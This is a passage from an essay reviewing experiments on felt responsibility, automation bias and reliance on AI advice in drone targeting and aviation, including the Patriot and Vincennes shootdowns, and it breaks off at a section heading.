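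Only passing things on probably weakens people's resistance more than being far from the weapon does. If these results carried over directly to drone strikes, the people furthest from the trigger would be the readiest to go along. But in Uruzgan, the clearest objections came from analysts in Florida and a lawyer at Kandahar, all far from the trigger. Unlike Kilham and Mann's transmitters, they had the job of forming an opinion.

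Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, uses real but mild shocks in similar situations to study the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing an outcome by one's own action. People asked about this feeling directly may want to look responsible or innocent, so researchers often measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to underestimate the delay more when they pressed the key of their own accord than when they had little choice. If the real delay averages 500 milliseconds and a participant's estimates average 380, the underestimate is 120 milliseconds. Researchers call this effect temporal or intentional binding, and they take a larger underestimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

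In 2016 Caspar and her colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of volunteers could shock each other for a small payment. The volunteers judged the delay between their action and a tone that followed it to be longer when the experimenter ordered them to give the shock than when they chose freely. In a 2022 paper on intermediaries, Caspar and other colleagues found no difference in the sense of agency between people who gave an order and people who relayed it, whether a human or a robot carried it out.

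In a more recent experiment, Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of officer cadets and civilians while they played either the agent, who gives the shock, or the commander. They reported in *Neural correlates of the sense of agency in free and coerced moral decision-making* that participants in both roles had a weaker sense of agency when following orders than when acting freely. The sample was 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*. The two populations relied on similar brain regions but differed when they resisted orders, according to a project summary, *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*.

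Officer cadets may not be typical of the military. Axel Cleeremans, one of Caspar's co-authors, pointed out in Discover's *What happens in our brain when we're given questionable orders* that these cadets were training to take responsibility for their actions, and that an earlier study had found a weaker sense of agency among people of low rank. American sensor operators are enlisted, so orders might affect them more than the cadets' results suggest.

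### Deciding with a machine

Some of the same effects appear when the other party is a machine. In a 2020 experiment by Francesca Ciardo and colleagues, participants had to stop a balloon from inflating before it burst, either alone or beside a small robot that could also stop it. They rated their control over the outcome lower when the robot was there. An air pump that could not act by itself did not have this effect, so it seems to matter whether people see the machine as something that acts. The experiment measured feelings, and the only stakes were points in a game, with no moral consequences.

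Caspar has also worked with researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels on simulated decisions to fire. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 cadets play drone operators in front of a radar grid. If an enemy appeared and the cadet held fire, five allied soldiers died. Attacking killed the enemy, but in the difficult trials it could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability of 10% to 50% depending on how close they were.

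The cadets did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the program only marked the area where allies were at risk. At the middle level, it added a scale showing the expected losses, and at the highest level, it recommended whether to attack. After each level, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 84 to 72 to 59. The drop from the lowest level to either of the others was statistically significant, but the drop from the middle to the highest level was not.

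The level of help had no significant effect on how often the cadets attacked, although the result came close to the usual threshold (p = .07). In the difficult trials they attacked 54% of the time. The attack rate is a poor measure of the machine's influence, because a cadet who obeyed every recommendation would also have attacked about half the time. Of the 15 combinations of risk and number of allies, attacking had the lower expected loss in seven, holding fire had the lower expected loss in another seven, and the two choices were equal in one. The recommendations were good advice in this experiment, since the machine always recommended the choice with the lower expected loss when there was one. Cadets made that choice in 96% of all trials with a recommendation and 93% with the risk scale, so the recommendation had some influence.

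Cadets rated themselves much less responsible when they had more help, but their estimates of the delay before the tone barely changed. The difficult trials produced weaker binding than the easy ones, at 119 milliseconds compared with about 146. Salatino and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because earlier research had linked moral decisions to a stronger sense of agency.

They suggest that the two measures reflect different processes, one of which is closer to conscious judgement, and they cite earlier work in which the measures also disagreed. This is plausible, but it makes the interval method harder to interpret. If binding can stay the same while people report feeling far less responsible, a change in binding under orders may not mean that people feel less responsible. The method measures time perception, and a cadet who has just struggled with a hard choice may judge a short delay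 differently for reasons unrelated to agency. The ratings are also open to bias, because cadets who rate themselves once after each level of help can easily guess what the researchers expect.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues added civilians and infrastructure to the scenarios in a second experiment, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025). The 36 participants, who were cadets and officers, had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They rated their responsibility after every decision.

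Their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. It was 71 under high time pressure and 73 under low. Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult trials, 96% of those where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. The type of trial is the only factor the researchers report as having changed the attack rate.

Both papers report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with a condition after setting aside other known sources of variation. For the effect of machine help on felt responsibility, it was .36 in the first experiment and .25 in the second. Both are large by the usual conventions, but the second corresponds to a drop of only six points on a 200-point scale. The researchers compared each participant's responses across conditions, and in that design a small shift can produce a large value if most people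 shift the same way. The average participant felt fairly responsible with or without the AI.

The lower responsibility ratings under time pressure are weak evidence that haste leads to overreliance on AI, though Salatino and colleagues take them as support for that idea. Someone may feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed the AI, and the paper doesn't report how often participants took the AI's advice or how often that advice was wrong. Detecting overreliance requires bad advice that people can follow or reject, as in the simulated drone flights of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

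### Letting a machine do it

Behaviour changes more clearly when people hand over an act that benefits them. In a study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls, and people could earn more by reporting falsely. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to an AI by choosing a general goal, such as accuracy or profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. According to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*, the project comprised 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, and people cheated more readily the less they had to spell out to the machine.

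People who give a machine a vague goal can profit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis argued that interfaces should make it harder to hide behind the machine. He places the first layer of responsibility with the user, especially one who encourages unethical behaviour.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a similar pattern with money. Participants divided a sum between themselves and another person and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who did gave significantly less and tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI. Generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish people were, plausibly because they have more guilt to avoid. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who used it may have already meant to give less.

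Participants in these experiments get paid for lying about a die roll, whereas cadets in the drone simulations gain nothing by firing. Delegation gave the participants an excuse to do something they already wanted to do. If the same thing happens in war, machine advice would lead to excessive killing mainly where commanders or crews already want to strike and are looking for permission. The Predator crew in Uruzgan was in that position, though it had no machine advising it. Where people don't already want to strike, feeling less responsible might only make them careless, which can lead them to wrongly hold fire as well as wrongly shoot.

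None of the money experiments was about killing, and none of the drone simulations rewarded it. The experiments also differ in what they measured and whom they tested:

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané | Civilian students | Behaviour | Fewer and slower reports of a seizure when others seemed to be listening |
| Milgram's assistant variation | Civilian men | Behaviour | 37 of 40 assisted to the end |
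| Kilham and Mann | Civilian students | Behaviour | People who relayed orders obeyed more than people who gave the shocks |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2025 | Officer cadets and civilians | Feelings, from interval estimates | Weaker sense of agency under orders |
| Ciardo and colleagues | Civilians | Feelings, from ratings | Less sense of control beside a robot |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2023 | Cadets | Both | Less felt responsibility with more help, but no significant change in attacks or interval estimates |
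| Salatino and colleagues, 2025 | Cadets and officers | Both | Slightly less felt responsibility with AI, and no reported effect of AI on attacks |
| Köbis and colleagues | Civilians | Behaviour | Far more cheating through an AI |

No experiment has shown that a machine makes military personnel feel less responsible and therefore kill more people. Researchers can also test whether responsibility affects behaviour by making people more accountable and seeing whether they check a machine more carefully, as some have done in flight simulators.

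### Moral disengagement and the distress of drone crews

The psychologist Albert Bandura believed that felt responsibility does restrain killing, and that drone warfare removes the restraint. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, starts from the idea that people normally avoid doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it. He uses the term moral disengagement for the ways in which they avoid this self-condemnation, and he lists eight of them:

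- People can change how they see the act. They justify it by a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. Bandura's examples include the use of "jackpot" for a successful strike and the argument that drones are more humane than other weapons.
- They can change how they see their own part, by shifting responsibility to superiors or spreading it across a group. Dividing a killing into small tasks helps, because each task looks benign in isolation.
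- They can ignore, play down or dispute the harm, as officials do when they claim that strikes kill very few civilians.
- They can change how they see the victims, by denying their humanity or by blaming them for what happens to them.

Parts of this fit the Uruzgan transcript well. The Predator pilot clearly shifted responsibility upwards by saying that worrying about civilian casualties was the captain's business. There is also some experimental evidence that willingness to kill depends on how people see the victim. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) gave Air Force cadets and civilian students a simulated drone mission in which they could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants were less willing to do so when that person had a higher social "value", especially in the military version of the task.

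Bandura's article interprets leaked documents, news reports and official statements, and he did not test his interpretation on drone crews. He acknowledges that little is known about the pilots' attitudes and inner lives because of secrecy. Much of his evidence is about how governments describe strikes to the public, and crew members may not believe those descriptions.

One objection is that many crew members are distressed by their work. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research, most of it by US Air Force medical researchers. About 20% of drone operators had clinically significant emotional distress, compared with 11% of airmen in noncombat jobs. About 4% to 5% of operators reported symptoms that would meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 2% of the noncombat airmen. Estimates for soldiers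 returning from combat ranged from 4% to 18%. Only 1% of operators had PTSD in their medical records, so many cases may never be reported to a doctor.

Bandura knew about the operators' distress and thought it supported his argument. In his view, operators suffer because they see the people they kill in close-up, and because they have to switch their morality off for a shift and on again at home. He notes that the deaths that haunted them were those of civilians, which they could not justify to themselves. One pilot insisted that he had had good reason to kill, but still went through it in his head "over and over and over".

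The surveys don't support Bandura's view of what causes most of the stress. In two of the studies that Hijazi and colleagues reviewed, operators blamed long hours, rotating shifts, boredom, understaffing and the strain on their families, and did not rate killing civilians or seeing death and destruction as a main cause. Bandura dismissed the Air Force's explanation of heavy workloads too quickly, because the operators gave it too. But they had reasons to be guarded, since the surveys came from their employer and it is safer to complain about shifts than to admit feeling guilty.

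Overwork and guilt may also affect different people. Most operators have lasting trouble with the shift pattern, while a smaller number can't forget a particular strike. Clinicians use the term "moral injury" for lasting harm from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. A military psychologist who treated drone operators said that many of them experience it, but Hijazi and colleagues found too little research to say how many. They cite studies of American Vietnam veterans in which those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even when the killing was officially sanctioned.

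Operators' distress rules out the crudest version of Bandura's account, in which they kill at a distance and feel nothing. It is weaker evidence against the version he held, because someone can set moral doubts aside for the minutes before a strike and feel terrible about it for years. But Bandura can then explain calm as disengagement and distress as the result of having to disengage, so neither reaction would prove him wrong. A fair test would measure how operators think about responsibility before a strike and check whether those who shift it to others fire more readily and suffer less afterwards.

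The surveys also cover only some of the people involved in a strike. An operator may watch a man with his children for weeks before firing, and afterwards sees on screen what the missile did. An officer who approves a list of names, or an engineer who adjusts the program that produced it, may see none of this. Moral disengagement, if it is common anywhere, is more likely to be common among these officers and engineers than among the crews.

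## Flight simulations on following a wrong machine

In the 2023 drone simulation, the program never gave the cadets bad advice, so nobody could tell whether they would have followed it. In the 1990s, the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick had tested whether people follow wrong advice from a machine. They gave people a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that was usually right, and made the aid fail at chosen moments while the correct information stayed on the screen. Agreement with wrong advice is still the most common measure of automation bias.

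### An aid that failed twelve times in a hundred

Their 1999 study used 80 students and a desktop simulator from NASA. Skitka's final report to the agency, *Automation*, describes a screen with four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took the most constant attention. In another, the student pressed a button whenever a small square crossing a map passed a marker. The third showed gauges that sometimes moved into a red zone, and the student had ten seconds to respond before the gauges returned to normal. In the fourth, the aid announced each event and recommended a response. Half the students flew without the aid.

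Each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid gave no message for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right. A student who noticed a conflict therefore had no reason to follow the aid.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the same percentages and called them alarming.

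Students who had the aid still did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses over the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they gave about 83 correct responses, compared with 72, a gain of about eleven. When it failed, they gave about six fewer than students without it. The simulation counted every event equally. But in a targeting office, the six extra errors could cause deaths while the eleven extra correct responses saved only minutes, and a higher overall score would then mean very little.

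The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can follow a machine's wrong instructions even while underestimating its reliability.

Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more mistakes of both kinds. The correlation with following wrong instructions was high, at .66. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, with a machine in place of a colleague. But the correlation is based on only 39 students, and they answered after the flights, when those who had relied on the aid might have described it this way to explain their own behaviour.

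A preference for action could also explain the 65%, because the aid's wrong instructions were to do something, while the gauges usually indicated that students should do nothing. Skitka tested this by giving 70 other students a written case about a smoking aircraft, in which the computer recommended shutting down one engine and the gauges indicated the other. She told the students how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. In a second case, a car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the driver should stop, and 69 students again showed no preference on average.

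Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mostly because they don't look at anything else. If she is right, an analyst may judge contrary evidence quite well when it appears next to the software's recommendation, with accurate reliability figures for both, but probably won't go looking for it. This is only suggestive, though, because reading a written case is much easier than flying.

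Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had broken a rule they knew, which is a reason to be wary when a military cites its written procedures as proof that its officers check the software's recommendations.

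### A second pair of eyes

Several people usually review a strike, so it matters whether two people catch more of a machine's errors than one. Skitka and her colleagues tested this with 144 students. Of these, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the screen and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

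Across the whole experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and adding a second crew member did not significantly change either number. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, and either can alert the other, the pair should miss only about 10%. So either the partners tended to miss the same events or one of them noticed and said nothing. Extra listeners also failed to improve the seizure victim's chances of getting help in Darley and Latané's experiment.

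The co-pilots may have monitored unusually poorly because they were also solving multiplication problems, and a reviewer with no other task might catch more errors. But staff in an operations centre usually have other tasks. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of real pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

In the same experiment, the experimenters told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told a second group that they must. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. On average, students in the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, and only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to every message for half the students had no effect.

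In the crew study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that none of this reduced the number of missed events. A plausible reason is that people can doubt a wrong instruction but have nothing to doubt when an alert is missing. Such training might make an analyst question a "rocket launcher" label, but it would probably do less to help her find a child the software hadn't marked.

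### What people have to answer for

The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. In another student experiment from 2000, the same three researchers found fewer errors when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This makes sense because someone who has to answer only for speed has a good reason to follow the machine without checking it.

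Imposing accountability was less effective with pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots of highly automated aircraft. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. This may only mean that conscientious pilots check more. Instructions may also add little to the responsibility that airline pilots already have for their passengers.

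*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment, closer to combat, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Romeo and Conti (2025) put it too strongly in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* when they write that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy. They reviewed only studies published since 2015, which leaves out the experiment from 2000. Their main evidence is a hiring simulation with 93 participants, in which stressing people's responsibility didn't make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. They also cite an earlier review that describes accountability as ineffective on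 its own.

Together, the experiments suggest that accountability can help when people must answer for the accuracy of their decisions and have some way to check the machine. Neither condition is guaranteed in a chain of approvals. A superior may praise an officer for the number of targets he processes, and the officer may have no access to the evidence behind a score. Holding him accountable for a wrong strike might then assign blame but do little to prevent another.

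### Why people stop checking

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system less than it requires. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wrote that this happens when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the student experiments, participants had to operate the joystick constantly, while a computer seemed to be monitoring the gauges for them.

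Experience with the machine can make this worse. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, checking looks more like wasted effort, so they check less the next time. This can happen even if they don't think the machine is more reliable than they are, which fits the students who underrated the aid and followed it anyway.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. They argued that automation bias depends partly on the same shift of attention, but also involves using the machine's output as a shortcut in deciding. They thought training could not prevent the bias. Skitka's results are a little more hopeful. Teaching students about the bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, though they still followed more than two out of six.

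If attention is the problem, a consistent machine should be harder to monitor than an erratic one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of West Point cadets, cites a review that supports this, finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate machine can still be safer, even if its users stop checking it. Suppose a program makes six mistakes in every hundred recommendations and its users catch two, leaving four. A better program makes only one, but its users have stopped looking and miss it. That leaves three fewer errors, but the human check no longer prevents any, and an official would be wrong to call it the safeguard against the one that remains.

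### Remedies for AI advice

The early aids gave short, simple instructions. AI systems can also give explanations, and many designers have hoped that these would help users spot mistakes. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total, most often in healthcare, and found little evidence that explanations did so.

In one of those experiments, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. An experiment on chemotherapy prescriptions tested four kinds of explanation, and none made people noticeably better at detecting wrong advice. Other experiments found that complicated explanations overloaded people and that very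 simple ones misled them. The mere presence of an explanation can also make the machine seem more trustworthy.

In one exception, a maze-solving experiment with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This fits the idea that people check a machine's answer when checking takes little effort. For drone video, a link to the exact seconds in which a supposed rifle appears might therefore help more than a paragraph on how the software recognises rifles, though no study in the review tested this.

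In an experiment with 199 participants on replacing ingredients in meals, making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Some versions of the AI assistant showed its advice only on request, only after a wait, or only after the participant had made a first choice. Participants trusted and liked these versions less because they took more effort. A military that chose its software by asking operators which version they preferred could easily end up with the more dangerous one.

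Deciding before seeing the machine's answer has risks too. In an experiment with radiologists and cardiologists, some doctors who first made their own diagnosis kept to it when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed, they could later trust it too readily. A commander who has already decided that a convoy is hostile would be similarly reassured if software agreed, and might dismiss it if it didn't.

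People also followed the AI's suggestion less when they had more time after seeing it. Expertise gave partial protection. In a study of 27 radiologists, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. So even very good analysts would probably do much worse with bad software than with none.

Three of the experiments, including one with 124 police officers, did not find automation bias. Participants mainly followed advice that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti doubt that this accounts for the other results, because some experts in the review followed AI advice that they had rated as poor. Both patterns can occur, and they need different remedies. Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the advice might help those who would otherwise copy the machine, but it could make someone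 who already wants to strike more certain.

### Patriot batteries in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had misclassified as an anti-radar missile, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

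The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes as "brittle" decision algorithms that can mislead people because they don't account for every relevant condition. Coalition aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles over Iraq and Kuwait, so even a small rate of false classifications was dangerous.

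Both cases resemble the wrong instructions in the flight simulations, but the Patriot crews were in a worse position than the students, who had gauges that never failed. The Tornado apparently wasn't sending a working identification signal, and the Patriot crew had very little time to look for other evidence, so automation bias is a partial explanation at most. The Army's decision to train operators to trust the software probably explains more than any weakness in the operators.

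Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also describe the opposite error, rejecting a machine that is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. They cite an earlier policy brief, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

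The Navy's own investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that the crew misread correct data from the ship's system, not that the captain rejected a clear identification of the plane as an airliner. The ship's recorded data showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The investigators thought that stress and the crew's expectation of an attack had distorted how they read the data.

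This makes the Vincennes an imperfect example of algorithm aversion. The crew acted against a correct machine output, but little suggests that they distrusted computers. They were more like the Predator crew in Uruzgan, who saw a threat because they expected one. Still, if the crew had deferred to what Aegis recorded, the 290 people would probably have survived.

Teaching crews to distrust their machines is therefore a poor response to the Patriot shootdowns. Distrust will prevent some deaths where the software wrongly reports a threat, but it will cause others where the software is right and frightened people are wrong. The student experiment had the same trade-off, since students who ignored the aid completely would have avoided about six errors but lost about eleven correct responses.

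It would be more useful to make crews check the particular facts an attack depends on, whether they come from software or from a colleague. On the Vincennes, that would have meant reading the aircraft's altitude twice, a few seconds apart, and seeing that it was rising.

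## Experiments on identifying targets with AI advice

The students in Skitka's flight simulator could always check the computer aid against gauges that never failed. Someone judging from the air whether a building holds fighters or civilians rarely has anything as reliable to check. Two groups of researchers have since given people military identification tasks, asked for an answer, and then shown them advice that was wrong about half the time. In one task, people had nothing to check the advice against, while in the easier rounds of the other, they could compare the picture with a guide.

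### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and his colleagues describe two experiments using a pretend drone mission. The first tested 135 participants, mostly young women, in a laboratory at the University of California, Merced. The experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also told participants that enemies who escaped would harm civilians, so refusing to fire at anyone would not keep people safe.

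The mission had 12 destinations. At each one, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a life-sized robot, physically present or projected on a screen, gave its own answer. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

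The robot could not process images. The experimenters had programmed it to disagree with half of each participant's first answers, regardless of whether they were right. In its introduction, the robot said it could analyse this sort of picture, it could make mistakes, and the final decisions were up to the participant. Participants did not learn during the mission whether any answer was correct.

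Participants' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. In 61.9% of disagreements, their decision about the missile went against their first identification.

If first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in the others, these figures imply that participants changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. So they had some sense of when they were likely to be mistaken. But because far more of their first answers were correct than wrong, about 38 correct answers became wrong in every 100 disagreements, while only 20 wrong answers became correct. The net loss over the whole mission was about half as large, because the robot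 agreed in the other half of the trials and people then rarely changed their answers. Accuracy would have dropped from about 72% to 63%.

The second experiment took place online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. Some worked with an animated version of the humanlike robot, and others with a plain device that had cameras and spoke the same lines. The rest had the plain device, which explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts in a text box. Participants' first answers were right 65.0% of the time. They changed 67.3% of the answers that the machine disputed, and went against their first identification in 66.7% of the decisions about the missile. Their accuracy after a disagreement was 41.3%.

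That last figure is odd. People who started at 65% accuracy and changed two-thirds of their answers at random would have ended up at about 45%. To do worse, they would have had to change their right answers more often than their wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. One possible explanation is that the first answers in the disagreement trials were more accurate than average. Bad advice clearly made people less accurate in this experiment too, but the size of the drop is less certain than in the first one.

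The machine's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Online, people changed 67.9% of disputed answers with the humanlike robot and 65.1% with the text box. This is useful because military software looks much more like a text box than a talking robot.

Everyone in both experiments committed to an answer before hearing the machine's. In the meal experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, versions of the assistant that asked for a first choice were among those that reduced reliance on wrong advice. In these two experiments, people still changed most of the answers that the machine disputed. Neither experiment had a human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have deferred to another person as readily.

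### When it makes sense to switch

Changing an answer because a machine disagrees can be perfectly reasonable. It depends on how accurate the person is and how accurate the machine is. Let p be the chance that the person is right and q the chance that the machine is right, and assume that there are only two possible answers and that the two make their errors independently. A disagreement then means that exactly one of them is right. The person is right and the machine wrong with probability p(1 − q), and the machine is right and the person wrong with probability q(1 − p). So after a disagreement, the chance that the person's first answer is right is

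p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

A typical participant in the laboratory had a probability p of about 0.72 of being right initially. The robot's advice was random, so its probability q of being right was 0.5. When the two disagreed, the formula puts the participant's chance of being right at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.14) = 0.72, the same as before. The disagreement contained no information, and the participant should have ignored it. If the robot had been right 80% of the time, the participant's chance would have fallen to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.224), or about 0.39, and switching to the robot's answer would have raised it to 61%.

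When a person and a machine disagree, switching to the machine's answer improves the chance of being right if the machine's accuracy, q, is greater than the person's, p. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes, because the cases in which both are right add equally to p and q. Shared mistakes change only the exact percentages.

The participants didn't know q and guessed it badly. In the second experiment, they rated the machine's ability at the task at an average of 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The more intelligent they thought the machine was, the more often they switched. Given their beliefs about the robot, they were following the formula. The experimenters had encouraged those mistaken beliefs by having the robot claim that it could analyse the pictures.

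Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult. Someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with an 80%-accurate machine in about 37% of trials, or four or five times in twelve. Six disagreements in twelve are only about one and a half times as likely with a machine that guesses as with one that is 80% accurate. A participant who wasn't sure of her own accuracy would have found it even harder to tell the difference.

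People also switched more when they felt less certain. In the laboratory, their average initial confidence was 49 out of 100 when they switched after a disagreement and 66 when they kept their answer. This is sensible because a person's accuracy varies from one picture to the next, so the same machine can be worth following on a blurred image but not on a clear one.

The robot's agreement also misled people. When it agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points. Agreement from a machine that guesses should not have changed their confidence at all, whereas agreement from an 80%-accurate machine would have raised the chance of being right from 72% to 91%. A targeting officer in this position would make no new mistakes, but she would be surer of the ones she had already made and perhaps less willing to listen to a colleague.

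The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept for a missile strike. If mistakenly killing a civilian is three times as bad as letting an enemy go, it makes sense to fire only when the chance that the target is an enemy is above 75%. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time, a machine is right 80% of the time, and there are equal numbers of enemies and civilians. When they disagree, the chance that the target is an enemy is 61% if the machine identifies an enemy and 39% if the person does. Both are below 75%, so an objection from either should stop the strike, regardless of which is usually more accurate.

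Agreement between a person and a machine is also poor evidence when most of the people under observation are civilians, even if both are fairly accurate. If only one building in ten holds fighters, and the person and the machine both identify a building as one that does, the chance that they are right is only about 53%.

### Which way the mistakes went

In the experiments in Holbrook's paper, the AI's advice was random in both directions, and the 61.9% of decisions that changed includes those of people who first saw enemies and then withdrew without firing. The experiments therefore don't show that AI persuades people to kill, though the paper's title could easily be read that way.

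People who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse than those who had first identified enemies. In both experiments, the odds of reversing the decision about the missile were roughly twice as high among those who had first identified enemies. If participants started with about as many "enemy" answers as "civilian" ones, the robot's advice prevented more strikes than it prompted. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance even to simulate killing, and suggest that in real decisions people might resist unreliable advice to do harm more than unreliable advice to refrain from it.

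I would not rely on this pattern outside the laboratory. The participants had just looked at pictures of children and had no comrades to protect. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan thought treating the convoy as hostile was the cautious choice, and someone who thinks that way might show the opposite pattern.

Some participants must have correctly remembered a civilian symbol but fired after the robot labelled it an enemy. The experiments show that people who follow unreliable advice identify targets less accurately, which leads both to wrongful killing and to wrongly holding fire. Which error becomes more common in practice depends largely on whether the machine more often mistakes civilians for enemies or enemies for civilians, even if users resist its "enemy" labels a little more than its "civilian" ones.

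The researchers acknowledge that the task bore "no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and was not especially stressful, and they want others to repeat it with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. The biggest difference from real work is probably that the final photograph contained no clue to the answer. Participants had only their memory to rely on, whereas an analyst can zoom in, wait, or check other sources.

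For the same reason, the experiments don't measure failure to check, which Skitka blamed for most of her students' mistakes. They are closer to the situation of an officer who gets a name and a score without the evidence behind them.

### Nine thousand people and a set of aircraft

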